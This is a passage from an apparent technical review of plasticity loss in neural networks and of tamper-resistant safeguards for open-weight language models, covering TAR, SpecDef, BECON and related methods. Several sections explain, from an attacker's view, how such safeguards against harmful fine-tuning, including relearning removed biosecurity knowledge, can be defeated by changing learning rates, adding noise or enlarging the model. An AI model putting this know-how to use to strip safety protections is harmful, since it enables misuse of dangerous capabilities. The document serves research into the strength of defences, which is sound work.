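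Fine-tuning on several tasks in a row can also make later ones harder to learn, but the effect seems mild. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained language models on mathematical problems, then programming, then general questions, and the later tasks became only slightly harder to fit. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) found that dormant units accumulated quickly in two 3-billion-parameter models during training on people's preferences between answers. But the language experiments showed that a growing number of dormant units doesn't reliably mean a model is learning less well.

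### Do long reinforcement-learning runs stall?

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems often stops helping eventually. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model that generates ideas for solving mathematical problems improved for the first few hundred steps and then levelled off. Performance later collapsed with one way of scoring the ideas, and only partly recovered. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) trained an agent on 363 tasks and found no improvement from a second pass through them and worse performance by the third. The agent's behaviour also became less varied, with entropy falling from about 0.9 to 0.6 by the second pass.

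Other experiments suggest that the training was often to blame for the apparent ceiling in these runs. *Golden Goose* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on 136,000 problems after more than 20,000 GPU-hours. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the same problems brought little gain. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model levelled off or got worse after only 300 steps of the same recipe. When the researchers trained the stronger model from the start on those problems plus 700,000 new ones, it did consistently better at the same number of steps, which suggests that it had little left to learn from the old problems.

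In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model stopped improving because its learning rate had fallen during training. The researchers resumed training from the stalled model at a constant rate for 2,000 more steps. Its share of correct answers, graded without regard to format, rose from 30% to 41%, and the share of answers in the required format rose from 11% to 98%.

Some runs don't stall within the usual training time. *PRISM* (2026) reports that several models, including one with 24 billion parameters, were still improving at mathematics or programming after hundreds of steps. If a run does stall, the clearest evidence that the weights are responsible would be that the model also struggles to learn from new problems at a suitable learning rate. An attacker would try new problems and a suitable learning rate anyway.

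## Can lost plasticity be restored?

Lost plasticity can often be restored, at least in the small networks where researchers have seen the worst losses. The known repairs range from overwriting a few weights to training a new network, and they differ mostly in how much of the old network's ability they discard. Many experiments apply a repair at regular intervals from the start of training, which shows only that the method keeps a network from getting stuck. Fewer experiments test whether a repair can free a network that is already stuck, which is what someone trying to get past a deliberate limit on learning would need to do.

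### Resetting the last layers

To counter the primacy bias, Nikishin and colleagues replaced the weights of the agent's last few layers with new random ones at fixed intervals, reset the optimiser's state for those weights, and continued training from the same replay buffer. This removes whatever was wrong with the old weights, so nobody has to diagnose the problem first. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plasticity loss is usually worst in the later layers, while the earlier ones hold features worth keeping.

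| Agent | Tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| DrQ | robot control from images | last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | robot control from exact positions | all | 501 | 656 |

On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human play. Each figure is the best result across several training settings, so the comparison is fairer than one at a setting where the ordinary agent does especially badly.

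An agent performs much worse immediately after a reset. On the robot tasks, it returned to its earlier level within a few thousand steps, and then surpassed that level on tasks where the primacy bias had held it back. It recovered this fast because it still had its replay buffer. When the researchers also emptied the buffer regularly, performance suffered badly. People who download a language model seldom get its pretraining data, so they would find it harder to restore the model's performance after a reset.

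### Replacing idle units

ReDo, the method of Sokar and colleagues, discards much less. At regular intervals it runs a batch of data through the network to find the dormant units, gives them new random incoming weights, and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If the threshold for dormancy is zero, the network's outputs on that batch stay the same, because these units contribute nothing to them before or after the reset. With the threshold of 0.1 that the researchers normally used, the outputs change slightly.

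A revived unit can learn even if its outgoing weights start at zero. The gradient for an outgoing weight is the unit's activity multiplied by the error at the next unit, so it can be nonzero even when the weight is zero. If the activity is 0.6 and the error is −0.5, the gradient is −0.3, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to 0.03. The incoming weights get no gradient at first, because that gradient has to pass through the outgoing weights, but they can learn once the outgoing weights have changed.

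On 17 Atari games, the performance of DQN agents collapsed when they made more updates per step than usual, and ReDo prevented this. At four times the usual number of updates, ReDo also did better than resetting whole layers or using weight decay. The agents with ReDo used it throughout training, so the experiment is better evidence about prevention than about repair.

Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, makes the same kind of change in much smaller steps. It tracks how useful each unit is and reinitialises a small fraction of the least useful ones after every training example. The rationale is that a network starts with varied random weights, and ordinary training uses up this variety without replacing it. Because the reset units contribute little, each reset does little harm to the network's existing abilities.

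Joudaki and colleagues tested whether continual backpropagation can restore plasticity in a network that has begun to lose it. They used a small prediction problem whose correct answers keep changing, and trained the network with plain gradient descent on the first half of 5 million examples. The rank of the features fell and the error rose. Both trends reversed after they switched to continual backpropagation.

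Replacing units does little to restore a network's lost ability to generalise. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 10% of their data and then on all of it. ReDo, continual backpropagation and a similar method all did poorly. This agrees with the earlier finding that methods for keeping networks trainable don't close the warm-start gap.

### Shrinking and straightening the weights

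Ash and Adams proposed a repair for warm starts that changes every weight at once. Shrink and perturb multiplies each weight by a number below 1 and adds a little noise:

$$w \leftarrow \lambda w + \sigma \varepsilon$$

The factor $\lambda$ shrinks each weight, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\varepsilon$ is a random draw. With $\lambda = 0.4$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = -1.5$, a weight of 2 becomes $0.8 - 0.015 = 0.785$. The version in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds freshly initialised weights, scaled by $1-\lambda$, instead of noise, so $\lambda = 1$ leaves the network unchanged and $\lambda = 0$ restarts it.

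Shrinking reverses the growth of the weights, and the noise can revive inactive units. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the outputs by $\lambda^L$. With three layers and $\lambda = 0.4$, all the outputs shrink to 6.4% of their former size, but the same category still has the highest output. A classifier therefore gives the same answers with less confidence, and only the noise can change them. A network that predicts quantities would get them badly wrong after the same shrinking. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* also points out this difference.

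The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. Too much shrinking erases knowledge and too little restores no plasticity. FIRE replaces this choice with a calculation. For each weight matrix $W$, it looks for the closest matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

$$\min_{\widetilde W} \lVert W - \widetilde W \rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ \widetilde W^{\top}\widetilde W = I, \qquad \text{with solution } \ \widetilde W = W(W^{\top}W)^{-1/2}$$

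The solution sets all the singular values of $W$ to 1, so a layer that had amplified some directions and almost erased others now scales them all equally. Han, Park and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this limits the sharpest curvature, evens out activity across units and keeps feature rank high. It therefore addresses several suspected causes of plasticity loss at once.

Computing the exact solution takes a lot of compute, so the method divides $W$ by its overall size and then repeats the step $X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5XX^{\top}X$ five times. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and almost exactly 1. A singular value of 0.01 reaches only about 0.08 after five steps, so directions that have almost vanished recover only partly. The procedure adds less than 1% to training time.

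In the warm-start test, FIRE beat every alternative on two of three image datasets. When data arrived in stages, its accuracy fell slightly or not at all after each repair, while a complete restart caused a sharp drop. The reinforcement-learning test is better evidence of repair because the researchers intervened once, halfway through training, and gave every method the same replay buffer and the same network with reduced plasticity. FIRE did better than shrink and perturb on all three Atari games, beat a complete restart on one, and came close to it on the other two.

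### Adding fresh weights beside the old ones

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, leave the old weights in place. They freeze the last layers of the network, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of a new random part. One copy learns and the other stays frozen. The output becomes

$$h_{\theta}(x) + h_{\theta_1'}(x) - h_{\theta_2'}(x)$$

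where only $\theta_1'$ changes. If the old part outputs 3.0 and both new parts output 0.2, the total is still 3.0. Once training has moved the first copy's output to 0.9, the total is 3.7. The old part's lack of plasticity no longer matters, because it doesn't have to learn anything.

Injection doesn't remove any of the agent's abilities when it is applied or change the number of trainable weights, so any later improvement is unlikely to come from a disruption to the agent's behaviour or a larger learning capacity. This makes injection useful for diagnosing whether an agent has stalled because it lost plasticity. Injection doubled the final score of an agent that had stopped improving in the game *Phoenix*, but made no difference to another that had stalled in *Assault*. Scoring above about 2,800 in *Assault* requires an action that had not mattered before, and the agent had not discovered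 it, which is a problem more plasticity can't fix.

Across 57 Atari games, injection scored 20% higher in aggregate than other methods of restoring plasticity during training. But in the FIRE experiments, it did poorly on three Atari games and three simulated humanoid tasks. The two studies used different agents and training settings, so it's hard to tell which result is more typical.

Nikishin and colleagues compare injection to LoRA, which also freezes a trained network and learns an addition to it. Many people who fine-tune language models therefore already use something like this repair, whether or not their models have lost plasticity. Injection still relies on features from the earlier layers, which may be damaged too.

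### Training a fresh network on the old one's outputs

Distillation discards the old weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes a version by Igl and colleagues (2020), who train a newly initialised network on stored data, using either the original labels or the current network's outputs as targets.

A new network trained on the old one's outputs needn't inherit its loss of plasticity, because it doesn't copy the old weights. For example, larger weights in a normalised layer slow the layer's learning but don't change its outputs. The new network gets the same targets whether or not those weights have grown, so it can't inherit the slowdown. The same is true of dormant or cloned units, as long as they don't affect the outputs.

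A student that faithfully copies a model's outputs also copies any problems that show up in them. The 4-billion-parameter model that trained on the same worked solutions 32 times almost always chose the same next token in a given context. A student that copied its probabilities would be just as repetitive, so reinforcement learning would have just as little variation to learn from.

Experiments support the general idea only indirectly. Sokar and colleagues trained a fresh network and one with many dormant units to copy a third network that played well, so their result doesn't show what a student learns from a teacher that has lost plasticity. Nikishin and colleagues came closer by training a fresh agent on a stuck agent's replay buffer, but the fresh agent learned from the stuck agent's experience, not from that agent's network outputs.

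Distillation takes the most compute of any repair, about as much as pretraining. The student model may also lose abilities that the training text doesn't exercise, since it learns only from the teacher's outputs on that text.

### Preventing the loss

The developer decides whether to prevent plasticity loss, because prevention happens during training. A developer who wanted to limit further learning would leave these methods out, and someone who obtained the model later couldn't add them retroactively. The methods are relevant here mainly because they show how avoidable the loss is.

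Layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights together nearly eliminated the loss of plasticity in several series of image tasks. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* compared a range of methods on four kinds of network, including a small transformer, and found that designs that smooth the loss landscape, such as layer normalisation, preserved plasticity best. In some cases they worked better than resetting the final layer. Normalise-and-project, one of the methods implemented in the software library *Plasticine* (2025), places layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their original length, which prevents weight growth from slowing learning.

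Normalisation is better at preventing damage than undoing it. Joudaki and colleagues found that it helps keep units from freezing or duplicating each other but doesn't separate units that are already perfect clones.

Another approach is to pull the weights towards the values they had at the start of training. Regenerative regularisation adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \beta \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

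where $\theta_0$ is the initial weights and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. An ordinary penalty on large weights would pull a weight that started at 0.3 towards zero, whereas this one pulls it back to 0.3. The random starting values differ from unit to unit, so the penalty also discourages units from becoming alike. The pull works against whatever the network is currently learning, however. In the FIRE experiments, networks with this penalty learned more slowly, particularly on two of the three image datasets.

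A more radical approach changes the activation function. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, begin with linear models, which have a single layer and no activation function. They prove that after $K$ steps of gradient descent on any task in a sequence, such a model's loss is above the lowest possible loss by less than

$$\frac{2D(1-\eta\mu)^K}{\eta K\left(1-(1-\eta\mu)^K\right)}$$

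where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ the smallest curvature and $D$ a limit on the size of the best weights. With $\eta = \mu = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the gap is less than a millionth of $D$. Nothing in the formula depends on earlier tasks. That is easiest to understand for a linear model with a squared-error loss: its curvature depends only on the data, so training can't wear it away.

Linear models stay trainable but can learn only very simple patterns. Deep Fourier features are meant to keep that advantage in a deep network by passing each unit's weighted sum $z$ through both a sine and a cosine. The slopes of these functions, $\cos z$ and $-\sin z$, can't both be zero because their squares always add up to 1. At $z = -2$, a ReLU unit has a slope of zero and gets no gradient, while the sine and cosine have slopes of −0.42 and 0.91. Networks built this way remained trainable on several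 sets of small photographs whose labels, categories or pixel orders changed over time.

Swapping the activation function of a finished model isn't a practical repair, because it would change nearly everything the model computes. But the activation function's effect on trainability does show that losing trainability depends on design choices and isn't an unavoidable result of long training.

### Tests on language models

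FIRE's language test used a GPT model with about 100 million parameters, pretrained on Wikipedia text and then trained further on a mixture of that text and web pages. The longer pretraining ran past its best point, the worse the unrepaired model did in the further training. With FIRE, the model did well even after 60,000 steps of pretraining. Shrink and perturb helped less, although the researchers had tuned it carefully and had not tuned FIRE. Restarting from random weights was worse than leaving the model alone, because the restored plasticity did not make up for the lost knowledge. The researchers did not test larger models.

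Few tests have used models above a billion parameters, and those are less direct. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model on eight tasks in a row. Early in each task, their method ranks the weights by the strength and consistency of their gradients, leaves the top 20% unchanged, and moves the rest halfway back to their values before the task. It then averages the weights over the remaining training. Final accuracy was 2–9% higher than with methods that merge separately trained models. However, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues consider eight tasks too few to show plasticity loss reliably.

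That score combines learning new tasks with remembering old ones, and averaging may account for most of the improvement. In a similar experiment on images, replaying stored examples alone gave 71.6% accuracy. Adding only the resets gave 70.8%, adding only averaging gave 72.3%, and adding both gave 73.6%. The resets also return weights to their values before the latest task, so they can't remove earlier damage.

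*When RL Fails after SFT* may report the clearest recovery in a model of this size. Liu and colleagues mixed an overtrained model's weights with the original's and recovered the lost gain from reinforcement learning. The method resembles shrink and perturb, but uses an earlier copy of the model instead of random weights. A developer who wanted to limit further learning would keep that copy private, and could later get around the limit by returning to it, without repairing the overtrained model.

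Han, Bordt and colleagues found evidence that stronger weight decay can help prevent loss of plasticity in models with up to 4 billion parameters. In their Llama-2 models, however, raising weight decay above 1.0 caused the rank of some attention matrices to collapse and performance to drop significantly.

Nobody appears to have tested ReDo, continual backpropagation, plasticity injection or distillation on a language model of more than a billion parameters that had measurably lost plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found lazy and collapsed attention heads, and suggest fixing them by adding noise, resetting individual weights, or giving the model extra tokens to absorb surplus attention. It is unknown whether these or any other repairs would work on such heads.

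### What the repairs mean for a ceiling

Anyone who has the weights can make as many copies as they like, try a different repair on each copy, and keep the one that learns best. Most of the repairs need few resources. Finding the dormant units takes a single batch of data, and FIRE's calculation needs no data. Libraries such as *Plasticine* already contain code for several methods, though it was written for reinforcement learning.

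Joudaki and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out restoring lost plasticity. It proves that plain gradient descent can't leave certain traps, whatever data it trains on, but it only applies when every change to the weights is a gradient step. It doesn't cover changes a person makes by editing the weights file directly.

The small network of clones whose eight weights are all 0.5 outputs $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both of its inputs however long it trains. Changing the two weights that lead into the first output to 0.7 and 0.3 doesn't alter any of its answers. Both middle units still output 0.5 for each input, so the first output is still $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$.

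It has changed the gradients. The errors for the first input are −0.5 and +0.5, so the error signal reaching the first middle unit is $0.7 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.1$. For the second unit it is $0.3 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.1$. On the next step the first unit responds more strongly to the first input and the second unit responds less strongly. For the second input the signs are reversed. The units begin to specialise, as the task requires, and ordinary gradient descent can then finish learning the task.

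Frozen units are no harder to restore. If a unit outputs zero on all the data, ReDo can make it trainable again without changing the network's outputs on those data. An attacker who doesn't know which part of the network was made hard to train can add noise to all the weights.

A network that escapes a trap may not regain all of its lost plasticity. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a rescued network can find solutions as good as those of a fresh one. The choice of repair also matters. Dropout freed networks with cloned units but sometimes did harm on the prediction problem with changing answers. But an attacker with one narrow purpose may not need a full recovery.

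The theorem offers more protection when people can train a model but can't edit it, as with a fine-tuning service where customers choose the data and the company runs the optimiser. If the model were in an exact trap and the company used plain gradient descent, no data would get it out. The company would also have to avoid dropout, weight decay and probably LoRA, whose new random weights could break the symmetry between clones. But a company with that much control could refuse the training job instead.

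## Can weights be altered so that training fails?

A developer can alter a finished language model so that it gives the same answers as before but collapses when someone fine-tunes it in an ordinary way. The change can take seconds and works on models with billions of parameters, but it gives little protection against someone who knows how it works. Researchers developed this approach after several years of trying to build models that resist harmful training specifically.

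### Training against simulated attacks

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) set the goal for much of the later work. They wanted a model that does its intended job well but is so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an adversary would rather start from scratch. Adapting it could require more data or more computing power, but their experiment measured only the data.

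Their method simulates the attack during training. In each round, a copy of the model trains on the harmful task for a few steps. The method then changes the original weights so that the next copy will do worse, while a second term in the loss preserves performance on the wanted task. They tested this on a tiny version of BERT, an early language model, using short professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns substituted throughout. The model was meant to identify each person's profession but not their gender. When they later fine-tuned the protected model to identify gender, it did no better than a model with random weights, even after 50 attempts to find good settings. Simulating 16 training steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

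Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method on image models in *SOPHON*. They trained a classifier on ten categories from ImageNet and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, an unprotected classifier reached 84.8% accuracy, a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the protected classifier reached 15.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The protected classifier's accuracy on the original categories was 96.2%, down from 99.6%. This looks much like a capability ceiling, but an attacker could still reach 62.7% by training a new network. Training from scratch takes little compute for small photographs and an enormous amount for a large language model, so the same resistance would be much more useful in a language model.

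Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called TAR. They first removed much of the model's knowledge about a dangerous subject, then trained it for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. When they tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. When they instead made the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, the defense eventually worked throughout the attack.

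They tested the result with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, the protected model averaged 35.2% after these attacks. The unprotected model scored 70.5%, and with the other defences they tested, accuracy returned to above 60%. However, the protection reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. The protection was also weaker against some learning rates that the training had not included, and against methods such as LoRA that train only a few weights.

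These methods all depend on guessing what an attacker will do. If the real attack differs from the rehearsed ones, there is no strong reason to expect the protection to hold.

### Why the steepest direction limits the speed

A different approach is to change the shape of the loss so that gradient descent is slow whatever data the attacker uses. Because steps overshoot along any direction with curvature above $2/\eta$, the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. For example, take a loss with two weights,

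$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\left(a x^2 + y^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the curvature along $x$ and the curvature along $y$ is 1. Suppose $x$ is already almost right, and learning the new task means moving $y$ from 1 to 0.

If $a = 4$, the learning rate has to stay below 0.5. At 0.25, half that limit, each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance along $y$, and $y$ falls to a thousandth of its starting value in about 24 steps. Raising $a$ to 40,000 lowers the limit to 0.00005. At half the new limit, $y$ needs about 276,000 steps to get equally close, although the loss along $y$ has not changed. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so very small updates may round to zero.

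For any loss with positive curvature in every direction, a standard result limits the distance that remains after $t$ steps at a suitable learning rate:

$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^t \lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the best setting of the weights and $r$ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a model that resists harmful training as one whose condition number is much higher for the harmful task but no higher for the tasks that people want.

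The attack studied here keeps the model's features fixed and trains only a new final layer. If that layer is linear and the loss is squared error, the curvature along a feature depends on how strongly the feature varies in the data. Suppose two features have curvatures of 4 and 1 on the harmless task, and 1 and 4 on the harmful task, so both tasks have a condition number of 4. Doubling the second feature multiplies its curvature by four. The harmless task then has curvatures of 4 and 4, which lowers its condition number to 1, and the harmful task has curvatures of 1 and 16, which raises its condition number to 16.

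This works only because the two sets of data vary most in different directions. Zheng and colleagues show that no choice of features can serve both aims if the directions match perfectly and rank in the same order of strength. This is a serious problem for limiting how much dangerous knowledge a model can learn, because legitimate and dangerous biology probably rely on many of the same features.

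In their largest experiments, the harmless task was classifying ImageNet photographs and the supposedly harmful one was identifying car models. In a vision transformer, the condition number for cars rose about eightfold while the ImageNet one fell to about a third of its original value, and ImageNet accuracy improved slightly. In ResNet-18, the condition number for cars rose only 2.4-fold, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. These tests show some selectivity, but they assume a weak attacker who leaves most of the network unchanged.

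### Spectral deformation

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, made curvature-based locking practical for large language models by giving up selectivity. They considered three ways to slow down fine-tuning. The first is to put the weights in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare and hard to find, and noise can move a model out of them. The second is to move the weights further from good solutions, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks. That leaves the third option, which is to raise the largest curvature.

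Calculating the curvature of a large model directly takes too much compute, but curvature has a proven connection to the weights of individual layers. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches signals in each of its independent directions. In a three-layer network, the part of the Hessian that links the first and third layers contains the second layer's weights as a factor, so inflating that layer's largest singular value usually increases the largest curvature. The effect can be weak if the stretched direction doesn't line up with the neighbouring factors, so inflating several singular values in several layers is more reliable.

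Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a chosen number. It also adds a second layer beside each of those layers to shrink the same directions by the same factor, so the model's outputs don't change.

A single signal shows why this disrupts training. Suppose the original network multiplies the signal by 0.5. With a multiplier of 10,000, SpecDef replaces this with two multiplications, by 5,000 and then by 0.0001, which give the same result. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. If that is 0.00001, one step changes the original weight, and therefore the signal, by 0.002%. The same step changes the new weight of 0.0001, and therefore the signal, by 10%. A few such steps may ruin the network's calculations.

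The attacker would have to use a much smaller learning rate to avoid this. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at all below a rate of about 0.000001. A large enough multiplier therefore leaves no rate that is high enough to teach the model anything and low enough not to wreck it.

They altered 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Then they fine-tuned the model on two tasks. In one, it relearned biosecurity knowledge that earlier training had removed. In the other, it learned to give harmful answers. Each run ended when the model scored above 60% on the task or when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. The researchers count the second outcome as divergence. They ran each test three times:

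| Task | Learning rate | Steps to target, unaltered model | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.000001 | 120 | all runs diverged | all runs diverged |
| Biosecurity | 0.00001 | 26 | all runs diverged | all runs diverged |
| Harmful answers | 0.000001 | 293 | some runs diverged | all runs diverged |
| Harmful answers | 0.00001 | 63 | some runs diverged | all runs diverged |

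A lock that is too weak may make an attack much faster. At the lower learning rate and a multiplier of 10,000, the runs that did not diverge learned to give harmful answers within about 20 steps, compared with 293 for the unaltered model. Larger gradients and more sensitive outputs speed up learning as long as training does not diverge.

The same thing happened when the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA. The unaltered model took 193 to 580 steps to reach the target, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged within about 10 steps. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, at least one run reached the target, and the runs lasted 16 steps on average.

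SpecDef had almost no effect on what the models could already do. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than one percentage point, and most changed by less. Altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. TAR, by contrast, needed 750 rounds of training, and the model's general knowledge score fell by more than 12 points when TAR was used for biosecurity.

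Rosati and colleagues also tried Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, three optimisers that adapt to curvature. Muon performed best, but all its runs still diverged with a multiplier of 100,000. This makes it less likely that choosing a better standard optimiser would be enough to defeat the lock.

The researchers count a collapsed model as a successful defence, which is reasonable because the attacker can't use it. But the attacker has lost only one copy of the model and a few minutes of computing, and can try again with another copy. The experiments show that a wide range of standard recipes fail, but the locking factor depends on the working recipe that needs the least compute. SpecDef also stops people from training the model for harmless purposes.

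### Why earlier defences failed

The same study tested ten earlier defences by having models relearn biosecurity at five learning rates. The table shows how many steps the attack needed to reach 60% accuracy against three of them. RMU and RepNoise disrupt a model's internal representations of dangerous subjects.

| Model | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 30 | 20 |
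| RMU | not within 510 | 40 | 30 |
| RepNoise | not within 510 | 40 | 30 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 126 | 66 |
| SpecDef, multiplier 10,000 | diverged | diverged | diverged |

RMU, RepNoise and TAR all appeared to work at the lowest learning rate tested, but a rate five times higher defeated all three. TAR still made the attack take about three to four times as many steps as it did on the unprotected model, but the attack is so short that even a fourfold increase adds only about a hundred steps. A model whose developer had filtered dangerous subjects out of its pretraining data resisted the attack for longer, for reasons unrelated to curvature.

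### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues also prove that nobody can make this kind of lock secure against a knowledgeable opponent. The first of the proof's two parts concerns where a developer could hide the extra curvature. It assumes that inputs to the network have a limited size and that activation functions and normalisation layers don't amplify signals much, which is true of common ones. Under these assumptions, a developer can raise the largest curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices.

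The second part gives the price of bringing it down again. If the largest singular value is $M$, a model about $k$ times as large can compute the same outputs with no singular value above

$$M^{1/k}$$

If the developer inflates a singular value to 100 million, an opponent can bring it down to 10,000 with a model twice as large, or to 100 with one four times as large. If the developer inflates it only to 10,000, the opponent can reach 100 with a model twice as large. The extra factor of 10,000 therefore only doubles the model size the opponent needs.

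The measurements fit this pattern. When the researchers altered a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small increase in the model's size restored normal training, even with a multiplier of one billion. When they altered every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a much smaller model, restoring normal training required making the model about four times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, six times for one million and ten times for 10 million. At 10 million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. If the number of steps also returned to normal, the locking factor in processor time would be only about three. It could be higher for a large model if the extra memory required more processors.

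SpecDef may be even easier to defeat than the theorem implies, since the theorem covers a whole class of methods. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef is not secure. Sakamoto and colleagues think that an informed attacker can, with negligible effort, detect and reverse known weight changes that preserve a model's outputs.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can improve safety where there is no adversary, for example by making it harder to remove a model's safeguards by accident. The methods could also hinder people with little skill or money, but would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. SpecDef could work on CodeBot, the imagined coding assistant that drifts as it learns from its users, because nobody is trying to undo it. But it would also stop CodeBot from learning anything useful, and the developer could get the same result by freezing the weights.

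A developer could try to avoid the problem by having training find a hard-to-reverse change instead of building one from a known formula. Sakamoto and colleagues tested a simple version of this on a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, using gradient descent to look for weights with sharp curvature and unchanged outputs. They tried 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run found weights with both very sharp curvature and the original outputs, although such weights exist, because rescaling the layers produces them. The approach may be unworkable because it relies on gradient descent to find weights at which gradient descent fails.

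### Why a high condition number is not enough

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out a gap in the original argument. Its formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance. A high condition number makes that limit fall slowly, but the true distance can fall much faster.

The two-weight loss shows how. With $a = 40{,}000$ again and a starting point of $x = 0.01$ and $y = 1$, the loss is $\tfrac12(4 + 1) = 2.5$. One step at a learning rate of 0.000025 takes $x$ to zero and reduces the loss to about 0.5. Although the condition number is 40,000, that step removes 80% of the loss, because most of the loss lay along the steep direction. This reduction may be enough for an attacker.

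The size of the gradient shows whether such fast progress is possible. At $x = 0.01$, the gradient is $40{,}000 \times 0.01 = 400$ along $x$ and 1 along $y$. If $x had started at zero, the gradient would have had length 1, and a step at the same learning rate would have lowered the loss by only about 0.000025. Harmful training is reliably slow only if the condition number is high and the gradient is small.

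Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on how much loss remains. With a condition number $r$ above 2 and all but the smallest usable learning rates,

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L^* \ge \left(1-\tfrac1r\right)^{3(t+1)}\left(L(\theta_0) - L^*\right) - c\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\tfrac1r\right)^{3(t-i)}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $c$ grows with the learning rate. A high condition number keeps the first term large. But if the gradients are also large, the second term can cancel it, and the formula no longer guarantees that any loss remains. The proof assumes positive curvature in every direction and gradients calculated from all the data at once, neither of which holds when people fine-tune language models. It is better seen as a reason for the method than as a guarantee about it.

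The method, BECON, trains the model towards a plateau, a region where the loss on harmful examples is nearly flat. At each stage it takes a trial step of fixed length $\rho$ in the direction that would lower the harmful loss fastest. For a short step, the loss falls by about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. BECON penalises this fall, which makes the gradient smaller.

It also tries to raise the condition number. Since the true curvatures are too expensive to calculate, it splits each batch of harmful examples into groups and uses the size of each group's gradient as a rough guide. It then pushes the largest up and the smallest down. This partly works against the plateau, which needs all harmful gradients to be small. The combination still did best in a test where Llama-2-7B trained on school mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples:

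| Training before release | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With a higher condition number | 20.1% | 15.0% |
| With a plateau | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7% | 15.4% |

The plateau had a much larger effect than the condition number, which supports the argument that curvature alone is not enough. This test represents a fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the data and the company runs the training. Across three models and three harmless tasks, BECON resulted in the fewest harmful answers in eight of nine cases, and its accuracy on the harmless task was close to or above that of the other methods.

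It was much less effective when the attacker had the weights and used only harmful data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B with three defences:

| Epochs of harmful training | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

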